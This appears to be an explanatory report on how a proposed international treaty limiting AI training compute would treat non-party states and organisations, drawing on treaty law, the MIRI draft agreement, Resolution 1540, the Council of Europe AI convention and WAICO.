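# Relations with states and organisations outside an AI treaty: observers, accession, trade measures and holdouts

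## What a compute limit is, and who counts as outside it

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a treaty in which states accept common rules for building and using AI systems. Like any treaty, it binds only those who consent to it. This is a bigger problem for AI than for many other subjects, because a powerful system may affect people everywhere, no matter where it is trained. The treaty's success can therefore depend on governments, territories and companies that never joined, and members have to decide whether to let them attend meetings, on what terms to admit them later, whether to sell them chips, and how hard to press them.

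The difficulty is greatest for an agreement that limits the computing power developers may use in training. Its members give up a possible lead, and a state that stays out may take it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These rough estimates are based on the gaps between leading developers in 2025. They cover the time an outsider would need to catch up, which may be much shorter than the time it would need to build something catastrophic.

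### Why computation is a workable thing to limit

A developer trains an AI model by running a very long calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The usual unit for the size of that calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer uses, and the running time. An inspector who knows the hardware and the dates can therefore work out the largest training calculation anyone could have run on it, without reading any code.

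*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most set their limits by the amount of computation used in training. One reason is that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, a regularity known as scaling laws. The other is that computing power, or compute, comes from physical objects. The paper borrows a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find it, suppliers can withhold it, and anyone can count it. Only a handful of firms can make advanced AI chips such as NVIDIA's H100, which is commonly used as a yardstick. A single H100 draws about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city and needs transmission lines that are visible in satellite images.

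Computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. Scaling laws summarise past observations and may not hold in future, and a developer with better algorithms can get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues concede that they would rather limit what a model can do, but they count operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and after training it may be too late.

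Some lawmakers already use thresholds of this kind. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Biden administration's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Thresholds in international proposals are usually lower, and Scholefield and colleagues list first thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25. In several of the proposals, crossing the lowest threshold triggers only oversight, not a ban.

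### The MIRI draft

The most detailed text is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called "the MIRI draft" from here on. MIRI is an American research group which holds that anyone who builds a superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. No state has adopted the proposal, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. Under the draft, an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of a Coalition Technical Body that tracks chips and adjusts the technical rules. Other parties may recommend amendments, but only the Council can adopt them. No party may conduct or permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs a prior report and the written approval of American and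 Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. For models that already existed when the agreement took effect, the draft caps further training (post-training) at 10^23 FLOP. Parties must also declare every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (16 H100-equivalents) and keep it in a monitored facility.

Developers had already trained models with more compute than the ban allows. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, by the count of Scher and colleagues, and MIRI's *Summary* gives about 30 above 10^25. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 exceeds the ban's limit, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit is deliberately low, to leave a buffer against better algorithms. But many of these models have open weights, so anyone can download them, and no treaty can recall them.

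### How a state becomes a party

States become members of a treaty in steps, and their duties change at each one. They first negotiate a text and adopt it. Adoption is the formal act that fixes the treaty's form and content, according to DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry. The treaty is then opened for signature, which in most large treaties is not the decisive step. Where a treaty requires ratification, the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains, signing expresses a state's willingness to continue the process but does not establish its consent to be bound. (The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and is also a depositary, or official custodian, of treaties.) Signing does immediately oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

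A state that has signed a treaty consents to be bound when it ratifies, which it does by depositing a formal document with the depositary, usually after approval at home. A state that did not sign can instead accede, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes as accepting an offer to join a treaty that others have negotiated and signed. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification and usually happens after the treaty has entered into force, meaning that it has become legally binding. In the strict sense, a party is a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force, and everyone else is a non-party.

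*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023), which predates the MIRI draft, proposes a moratorium at the same 10^24 FLOP and includes standard final clauses on how states join. Any state may sign before the treaty enters into force, signatories must then ratify, and other states may accede. The treaty takes effect 60 days after the second ratification. For each state that joins later, it takes effect on the 30th day after that state deposits its instrument of ratification or accession. If the second state ratifies on 1 March, the treaty enters into force for the first two on 30 April. If a third state that had already signed ratifies on 1 September, it becomes a party on 1 October, and for the five months in between it is a signatory but not yet bound by the treaty. The entry-into-force clause has an obvious gap, because any two states can trigger it, including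 two with almost no AI chips.

None of the fifteen articles in the MIRI draft sets out how a state signs, ratifies or accedes, or what brings the agreement into force, although the parties' 120-day deadline to gather their chips runs from the date it enters into force. MIRI expected governments to negotiate many details later, so the omission matters little in an illustrative draft. It would matter if states adopted the text unchanged. According to a United Nations glossary reprinted by FOPL, an association of Ontario libraries, a state can accede to a treaty that has no accession provision only if the negotiating states have agreed to its accession or later do so. MIRI describes a pact between two countries that other nations join later. Under the current text, those two countries would decide case by case which nations could join.

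### The kinds of outsider

The term "non-party" covers actors in very different positions. A signatory that has not ratified is the closest to membership. It has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and a government that began an enormous training run the week after signing would struggle to call that good faith. But it does not have to declare its chips or let inspectors into its data centres. A state that never signed lacks even the good-faith duty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and all three built the weapons.

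Former parties are also outsiders, and perhaps the most worrying ones, because they can use their years as members to acquire what the treaty lets members have. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a nuclear bomb. Miotti would let a state leave if it gives six months' notice and states its reasons. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must surrender or disable its covered chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. After it leaves, the state counts as a non-party, and under the draft members may still act against it if they find credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence.

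A territory of disputed status may be willing to accept every duty in the treaty but be unable to sign it. Any compute limit must deal with this problem in the case of Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips come from. China claims the island, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Who may become a party is a standing problem for depositaries, and the United Nations guide to the Secretary-General's practice as depositary has a chapter on it. Scher and colleagues propose borrowing from nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

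International organisations can join a treaty only if it is open to them, and neither AI draft is. Miotti's is open to "all States", and the parties to the MIRI draft are "the States concluding this Agreement". So the European Union, which has a training threshold in its own law, could not join either as written, though its member countries could.

Companies cannot ratify a treaty of this kind, so it applies to them through governments. Each party to the MIRI draft agrees not to permit a forbidden run by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Whether a firm is inside or outside the treaty therefore depends largely on where it operates. A developer from a non-party that rents chips in a member's data centre is subject to inspection for that run, because the chips are. If a developer from a member state builds its data centre in a non-party, it may be outside the treaty unless its home government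 claims authority over what it does abroad. Working out who is covered therefore requires knowing where the chips are and which government can give orders to the people running them, as well as which states have joined.

### What an outsider can do with 1,000 chips

The MIRI draft gives figures for estimating how much computing power an outsider needs before it matters. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster a party may leave undeclared, would take two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise, and chips running at half their top speed. Under those assumptions, one H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second and would need roughly a billion seconds to reach the banned level. That is about 11,700 chip-days, however the work is divided between the number of chips and the time they run.

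An outsider with 1,000 chips can exceed the limit in just under 12 days. At the draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, 1,000 would cost about $31 million, which nearly any government and a great many companies could afford. If the ability to exceed the limit were enough to make a non-party a threat, almost every non-party would be one.

The largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate as of September 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the ban's threshold. The same 1,000 chips would need 16 years to match it. The table extends the calculation to other cluster sizes, and its last column shows how hard Scher and colleagues judge a data centre of each size is to find.

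| H100-equivalents | Cost of chips at the 2025 price | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 2 years | 1,000 years | very hard |
| 100 | $3 million | 117 days | 160 years | hard |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | 16 years | unclear |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours | 1.6 years | probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 3 hours | 58 days | easy |

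An outsider that trains on 1,000 chips for 12 days produces a model on the scale of those anyone could download in 2025. This breaches the spirit of the limit but changes little in the world. Only outsiders that have at least 10,000 chips, or a realistic way of getting them, could overtake the members, and there are far fewer of these. They are also easier for other states to detect, which matters because a non-party has not agreed to reporting or inspections, and its neighbours must rely on evidence such as satellite images, electricity use and sales records. Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for sites with 10,000 chips or more, but only somewhat useful for sites with 1,000.

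The table's assumptions about precision and utilisation matter least. Using 16-bit arithmetic, or running chips at a quarter of their top speed, would double every time but leave the ranking unchanged. The frontier estimate is a year old, and any larger run since then would proportionally increase the time an outsider needs to catch up. A more serious problem is that the table assumes every outsider starts from nothing, when it could instead download an open model and train it further. With 1,000 chips, it would pass the draft's cap on such post-training, 10^23 FLOP, in a little over a day. It is hard to say how close to the frontier this would bring it, but the 16-year figure is an upper estimate.

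The weakest assumption is that algorithms stay fixed. Citing earlier research, Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, an outsider with 1,000 chips would do best to wait about two years and seven months and then train for eleven months. It would match the largest model of 2025 after three and a half years instead of 16. The cluster size that members should watch for would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research on more efficient training. If most of that research happens inside the member states, the restriction would also slow outsiders, since they could no longer read the results, but a non-party with good researchers of its own could continue the work.

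## What the law lets a treaty do to states that have not joined

At the chip speeds assumed earlier, a state with 20,000 H100s that stays outside a treaty limiting compute could pass the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours and match the largest run known in 2025 in under ten months. The treaty's members would like to forbid this. The law of treaties determines whether they can. Most of that law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers how states make, interpret and end treaties.

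### Duties and rights need consent

Under the basic rule in Article 34, a treaty gives a non-party neither duties nor rights unless the non-party consents. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that drafted the Convention, traced the rule to Roman contract law but based it on the independence of states. According to its commentary, the members disagreed about whether a treaty can by itself give a non-party a right, but all agreed that it can never by itself impose a duty.

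Courts had long taken the same view. In the Island of Palmas case of 1928, the judge held that treaties in which other powers recognised Spain's title to the Philippines could not bind the Netherlands, which had not signed them. The cap therefore does not apply to the state with 20,000 chips, even if every other state has ratified the treaty. The rule on rights can also disadvantage an outsider. In the Clipperton Island arbitration, Mexico accused France of ignoring a treaty rule on announcing the occupation of territory. The arbitrator refused to let Mexico rely on the rule, partly because Mexico had not signed the treaty. Likewise, if a member secretly trained a model above the cap, a non-party could protest but would have no claim under the treaty, however much the model endangered it.

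A state can take on a duty under a treaty without joining it. Under Article 35, the parties must have meant the clause to bind outside states, and the state must accept the duty expressly and in writing. The Commission's 1966 draft required express acceptance but did not require it to be in writing. *Treaties and Third States* (1975) describes the outcome at Vienna as a victory for a rigid view of consent over more flexible ones.

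In the Commission's analysis, a side agreement with the parties binds the outsider, so the outsider decides how much it accepts. The Treaty of Versailles had an article about customs-free zones on the French side of the Swiss border. Switzerland was not a party, but it wrote to France in 1919 that it could acquiesce in the article on certain conditions, and that it was not agreeing to end the zones. When France later argued that the treaty had abolished them, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the article bound Switzerland only to the extent that Switzerland had accepted it in the note. Similarly, the state with 20,000 chips could accept the training cap but refuse inspections, and it would then owe the members only compliance with the cap. In the MIRI draft, the training limits are promises by "each Party", so the members would first have to open them to outsiders through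 a new clause or a separate agreement.

A treaty can give outside states rights more easily than obligations. Under Article 36, the parties can grant a right to one state, a group of states or all states, and a state given a right is presumed to agree unless it indicates otherwise. The United Nations Charter, for example, allows non-member states to bring disputes before the Security Council or the General Assembly. A compute treaty might let any state ask for an investigation of a suspected secret data centre. A non-party could use that right without formally accepting it first, but it would have to respect the conditions, such as keeping the results confidential.

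The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) stresses that a treaty gives a non-party a right only if the parties intended to create one, and that a benefit alone is not enough. A slower AI race may make every non-party safer, but that would not legally entitle any of them to demand that the members keep it slow.

### Changing the terms later

Under Article 37, once a non-party has accepted a duty, neither side can change it alone unless they have agreed otherwise. This is awkward for a compute limit, which has to change over time. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds at once if waiting would be a security risk, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the members lowered the ban's threshold to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to offset a year of better algorithms, a non-party that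 had accepted a limit of 10^24 in writing would still be bound only by that limit. The members could ask it to accept future adjustments in advance, but it might well refuse to commit itself to whatever a body in which it has no vote decides.

A non-party's rights under a treaty are less secure than its duties. The parties can withdraw a right unless they evidently meant it to be irrevocable without the non-party's consent. The International Law Commission thought such rights needed some firmness, but it did not want to discourage states from granting them. If the members of an AI treaty let researchers from non-parties use a supervised data centre for medical work, they could therefore end that access later, unless the treaty or an understanding with those states ruled this out. A government deciding whether to stay outside and rely on such rights would have to consider that it could lose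 them.

### What a signatory already owes

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose, but it doesn't list forbidden acts. A signatory that moved its chips to hidden sites abroad before the first declarations were due would probably breach this duty, because later inspections might never establish an accurate count. One unreported run of 10^23 FLOP probably would not, because the reporting rules would not yet apply and the run would not defeat the treaty's purpose. Buying chips is harder to judge, because the MIRI draft allows parties to own them in monitored facilities, but a signatory could also be stockpiling them in case it never ratifies.

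A state can easily escape the duty, which ends once the state makes clear that it will not become a party. A government could announce this one day and start a forbidden training run the next. Article 18 also covers states that have ratified a treaty before it enters into force, provided that its entry into force is not unduly delayed. If a compute treaty took years to get its last necessary ratification, the duty could cease to bind the states that had ratified first.

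### International organisations

The 1969 Convention covers treaties between states. A second Vienna convention, concluded in 1986, extends its rules to treaties with international organisations, meaning bodies set up by governments, such as the IAEA, and not companies or charities. Forty years later it is still not in force. According to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986), 35 states must join, and organisations do not count towards that number. The United Nations lists 44 parties, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties between States and International Organizations* adds Portugal, which acceded in 2021. Only 33 of these 45 parties are states, so the convention needs two more. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China is on neither list.

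It therefore binds no one as a treaty, but any of its rules that are also customary law still apply. According to an essay on the website of FAO, the United Nations food agency, the treaty's adoption also strengthened the position of organisations in making treaties.

The Centre for International Law's *1986 VCLTIO* (1986), an unofficial text, repeats the 1969 wording in most of its articles on outsiders and adds the words "third organization". The main difference is that an organisation accepts duties and rights according to its own rules, and the law does not presume its assent. If a compute treaty offered both Japan and the European Union the right to attend inspections, Japan's silence would count as agreement and the Union's would not.

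It is less clear whether an organisation's promise binds its member states. When Bulgaria joined the 1986 convention, it declared that an organisation's treaty can create duties for its members only if they have consented in advance in each case. On that view, a promise by the European Union to respect a compute cap would not by itself make its member countries answerable to the treaty's parties. If the Union joined as a full party, the 1969 convention would still govern relations between the states in the treaty.

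### Other ways a rule can reach an outsider

Under Article 38, a treaty rule can bind non-parties if it becomes customary law, which consists of practices that states generally accept as legally required. The International Law Commission gives the Hague Conventions on land warfare as an example, and notes that the binding force then comes from custom, not from the treaty. The Vienna Convention is itself a partial example. lagen.nu's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) counts 119 parties, which leaves out dozens of states, including the United States. But LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* notes that the text largely codifies existing custom and so arguably binds every state.

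A compute cap is unlikely to become customary law. States would have to accept it widely as law, and a figure that a technical body can change at short notice is hard to recognise as a general rule. If governments openly trained models above the cap, that would also be evidence that no such rule existed. A broader duty, such as warning other states when a dangerous model escapes control, might become custom more easily, but probably not quickly enough to stop the state with 20,000 chips.

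The United Nations Security Council can act much faster. UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so it can bind a state that never joined the treaty on a given subject. This is still a form of consent, though the state gave it long before the subject came up.

The leading precedent is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It requires all states to refuse support to non-state actors who seek such weapons, to pass and enforce laws against them, and to control the relevant materials, including their export, transit and financing. These duties bound India, Pakistan and Israel, even though they never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The resolution did not require them to give up their own weapons, and it left the rights and obligations of parties to the existing weapons treaties unchanged. Chatham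 House explains that the Council could impose binding rules under Chapter VII of the Charter because it had found that the spread of these weapons threatens international peace.

Several governments objected that the Security Council was making law for the world. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005) argues that before 2001 even the Council's more ambitious measures concerned particular conflicts in particular places. In 2001 it imposed general duties on all states for the first time, against terrorism, and Resolution 1540 later did the same for weapons. According to the United Nations, Pakistan doubted in the open debate that the Council had any right to prescribe legislation to member states, and India worried that it was increasingly assuming such powers. Iran's representative called the draft a departure from the Council's mandate (*Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi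 on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*). Pakistan's ambassador, quoted by RFE/RL, added that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was the wrong one to oversee non-proliferation.

These objections changed the text but did not prevent its adoption. The sponsors revised the draft three times, and the UN Security Council's record (2004) shows a vote of 15 to 0, with Pakistan in favour. Pakistan still insisted that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". In *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the Pakistan Mission to the UN cited the sponsors' assurance that the resolution filled a gap in the law and left the specific legislation to each state. Scholars have not settled whether the Council can legislate, though Hinojosa Martínez concludes that it can. The unanimous vote suggests that it can do so when the subject is alarming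 enough. The vote is weaker evidence that states will then cooperate. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, found that some distrust remained even after the final text had met many of the concerns.

A similar resolution on AI could require every state to stop private developers from training above a cap and to control its chip exports. It would fit AI better than weapons in one respect, because companies do most of the largest training runs. But Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If an AI resolution copied that definition, a government could exempt a company it favours by licensing its training runs. The Council would therefore have to address what states themselves do or allow. It would also have to find that such training threatens international peace.

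The politics would be harder still. Arms Control Today reports that the United States spent almost three months drafting its proposal for Resolution 1540, three more persuading the other four permanent members and a final month persuading the rest of the Council. Seven months would fit easily within the couple of years that a joint American and Chinese pause might gain. But any permanent member can veto a resolution, so the Council cannot bind Britain, France or Russia against their will, or a state that one of them chooses to protect.

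Members can also use their domestic law. A state may set conditions for any company that sells in its market, wherever the company trains its models, and the European Union's AI Act already places such duties on foreign providers. A developer in the state with 20,000 chips might then have to prove that its model stayed below the cap before it could sell to customers in member countries. The developer's home government would take on no duty. Such conditions work only on companies that want those customers, and an army, a government laboratory or a firm with a large home market may not.

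### Where the line runs

Members need an outsider's consent to impose duties on it, such as declaring chips, admitting inspectors or halting a training run. They do not need its consent to promise one another that they will treat it differently. They can agree to sell it no chips, keep its models out of their markets, stop their own researchers from working in its laboratories and share satellite images of its power plants. Article 34 does not bar these promises, because the members carry them out themselves, even if they harm the outsider more than many legal duties would.

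An outsider still has its rights under other law, including its treaties with members, and these limit what members can do to it. Under Article 30 of the United Nations convention, if a member and an outsider both belong to an earlier treaty, that treaty governs their dealings with each other. A member that had promised in a trade agreement not to restrict exports could not answer a complaint by citing the compute treaty, so world trade law matters for chip bans.

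The law also limits how members can press other states to join. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if it was procured by a threat or use of force that violates the Charter. If members made a state join by threatening to bomb its data centres, its accession would be void. The article covers only force, so its text does not rule out economic pressure. The International Law Commission made an exception for duties that other states impose on an aggressor in conformity with the Charter, but declining to join a treaty is not aggression.

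### Two clauses of the MIRI draft

Article I of the MIRI draft, in the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, requires each party to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other parties against the development of superintelligence in non-party states. The law allows this duty because it falls only on parties. For example, a party that profits from selling chips to a non-party state could not obstruct another party's efforts to cut off the supply.

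But the clause does not make the measures lawful. A member that refuses visas to the outsider's engineers is usually within its rights. If it sabotages the outsider's data centre, the outsider has the same legal complaint it would have had without the treaty, because the members cannot give up another state's rights. Much therefore depends on the word "reasonable", which Article I does not define. The Vienna Convention tells interpreters to take account of other relevant international law, which favours reading the word as "lawful". The notes to the article suggest a broader reading. They compare a non-signatory's creation of even one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and add that it "must be treated accordingly". Members who took that literally might consider almost anything reasonable. However, obligations under the UN Charter prevail over those in other treaties, so Article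 I could not oblige a member to assist in a use of force that the Charter forbids.

A definition elsewhere in the draft by Scher and colleagues makes this more pressing. It provides that unauthorised AI development in violation of the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. It is unclear whether a non-party can violate limits that it never accepted. If the members decided that it could, a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would be enough to trigger the duty to assist. The members may agree on such a presumption among themselves, but it is not evidence of a non-party's aims, and the non-party could fairly reply that models of that size were freely available in 2025.

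The denial of chips is less carefully worded. The draft allows AI infrastructure only under international supervision, and Article I adds that only parties may "own or operate" chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and that non-parties "are denied such access". If this means that a non-party may not own such chips, it has no legal effect on a state that has not consented. The members would gain no title to the 20,000 H100s and no right to inspect or remove them. If it means that members must not supply the chips, it is a promise about their own conduct, which the Vienna Convention allows, subject to their other treaties. The draft's plan for carrying out the denial begins with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which fits the second reading.

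Scher and colleagues themselves quote better wording from the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, whose parties promise that they "shall not transfer such weapons to any State or non-State entity". A chip clause in that form would state exactly what each member must not do. It would still not cover chips that the outsider already owns or can make itself.

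## How today's AI agreements and bodies treat outsiders

No existing AI agreement limits computing power, so none has had to deal with a state like the one with 20,000 chips. But governments have founded several AI bodies since 2019, and the founders of each had to decide who could join and what outsiders could do. Anyone drafting a compute limit has little experience with AI to learn from beyond those decisions.

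### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Parties to the convention must ensure that the development and use of AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Among other things, they must have the risks assessed, make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine, and give those people a way to complain.

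In 2019 the Council of Europe began with a committee to study whether an AI treaty was feasible, and a second committee negotiated the text from 2022. The Council's 46 member states drafted it with the European Union and eleven non-member states. Five of the eleven (Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States) are permanent observers at the Council. The other six were Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry also took part.

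Helping with the drafting gave the eleven states a lasting right to sign the convention. Under Article 30 of the text published in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the only possible signatories are Council of Europe members, the European Union and the non-members that took part in the drafting. Peru, one of the eleven, has not signed but could do so at any time, while India cannot sign because it did not take part.

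India would need an invitation to accede under Article 31. The Council's Committee of Ministers, on which each member government has a seat, can send one only after the Convention is in force and every party has agreed. The Committee must then approve the invitation by a two-thirds majority that includes every party with a seat on it. Any single party can therefore block an invitation. Until the Convention enters into force, no state outside the group originally eligible to sign it can join. This excludes China and also Russia, which the Council expelled in 2022.

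### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories: 15 Council members, the European Union and five non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Those five are a little under half of the non-member states that helped to write the Convention. Only the European Union has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* reports that it did so at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Moldova.

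The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, and at least three must come from member states of the Council. The European Union counts towards the five but not towards the three, because it is not a member state. None of its 27 countries has signed separately, and unless one does, the three will have to come from states such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The Convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts at the fifth ratification. If four more signatories had ratified on 15 December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027, and India could not receive an invitation before then.

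*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the Convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but works for now mainly as a signal. A government that signs can say it supports the first binding AI treaty without yet having to change its laws, though it does take on a signatory's good-faith duty.

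The article suggests that governments are slow to ratify because parliaments and ministries need time, and because some governments may not want the Convention's supervisory body to start work. The first reason may be enough to explain the delay. The Council's Convention on Cybercrime, which also required five ratifications, opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004. The AI convention will have taken as long if it enters into force in spring 2027.

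The supervisory body is the Conference of the Parties, in which every party has a representative. It will review how parties carry out the Convention, make recommendations and hold public hearings. Portfolio notes that it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions, but that its interpretations could gradually become shared expectations. Non-European parties will sit in the Conference and contribute to its costs, but they will have no vote in the Committee of Ministers, which approves amendments. Still, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The Convention has no clause on observers, so the Conference will have to cover them in its rules of procedure. The Conference will not exist until the Convention enters into force, so neither the United States nor India currently has a seat.

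### Whether the concession on companies was worth it

The main dispute about the Convention concerns private companies. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the Convention's purpose. It must declare which it has chosen, and it can change that choice later.

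This choice was a concession to governments outside the European Union. During the negotiations, Euractiv reported that the United States, supported by several other governments, wanted to exempt companies unless a state opted to include them, and that the European Commission resisted. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who took part in the drafting, told Reuters in September 2024 that the result was a double standard, with less scrutiny for companies than for public bodies. She also thought the duties were so broad and full of caveats that they might be hard to enforce. Her objection about companies is especially serious for AI because companies build most of the powerful systems.

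The Council of Europe presents the options as two ways of complying with the same principles. A party that takes the looser option must still respect its existing international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and address the risks that companies create. When the Council adopted the text in May 2024, its Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, stressed the need for a legal standard that states on different continents support. A treaty with strict rules for companies but only European parties would not have bound the country with the most advanced AI companies.

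Only three signatories have made declarations so far, and these do not match the sides taken in the negotiation. Norway's declaration, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, applies the full duties to companies. The European Union does the same through its AI Act for companies that sell or use AI systems in its territory, which changes little because the Act already covered them. Ukraine, a Council of Europe member, chose the looser option. No non-European signatory has made a declaration yet.

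So far the concession has brought five non-European signatures and no ratification. If the United States or Japan ratifies, the case for the concession will look much stronger. If neither does, the drafters will have weakened the duties for Ukraine and perhaps other European states and gained little in return. The damage is limited because any party can still choose the strict option.

This compromise would not work in a treaty that limits compute. A state that promised "other appropriate measures" instead of a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have promised hardly anything, because the obligation is to stay under that number. The drafters could be flexible about how a state proves compliance, but much less so about the cap.

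Ukraine's other declaration excludes the Ukrainian territory that Russia occupies from the Convention until Ukraine regains control there. This is sensible, because Ukraine cannot enforce anything in those areas. A compute limit would have the same gap, since a data centre could stand on a party's territory and still be outside the treaty in practice.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations avoids most of these questions because nearly every state is already a member. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 experts for three years on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They serve in a personal capacity, so no government has a seat. They summarise the evidence on the risks and effects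 of non-military AI but may not prescribe policies.

The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, which companies, researchers and civil society can also attend. It does not negotiate binding rules. The resolution scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

A state that objects to these bodies cannot block them. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, the Associated Press reported a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel started work anyway, because the United States has no veto in the General Assembly and the panel needs nothing from it except perhaps information. A body that had to inspect American data centres could not have started work over US opposition.

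People whose government has no UN seat have the weakest position here. Taiwan cannot vote on the panel's members or speak in the Dialogue as a state, even though the panel can hardly assess AI without discussing Taiwanese chips.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, at China's invitation and with the UN Secretary-General present. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam followed on 31 July.

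The fullest account of the WAICO agreement is Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), a Russian opinion article of September 2026. Sytnik sits on a Russian expert council for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and is broadly sympathetic to WAICO's aims, which makes her list of its gaps more persuasive. Any state may join WAICO. Each member has one vote in the governing council, which seeks consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, and members settle disputes through consultations, with no compulsory arbitration.

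On paper, WAICO is much easier to join than the Council of Europe's convention. Its members have equal votes, but that does not give them equal influence. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, the Chinese government is the depositary, and it has no permanent independent body of scientists. With the council's approval, WAICO may accept voluntary contributions from states, companies and individuals. The agreement does not cap any donor's share or require a public register of donations.

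Outsiders can also take part without joining. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that the council may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. Bangladesh has chosen this status, according to Sytnik, and Singapore was still considering an invitation to join. The clause does not mention companies, so they may be able to donate but cannot be observers.

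By 12 August, China's foreign minister had counted 38 founding states. None belongs to the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, or to the European Union. Only seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed, while India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. Sytnik thinks India may join if WAICO proves truly multilateral and gives its members real influence.

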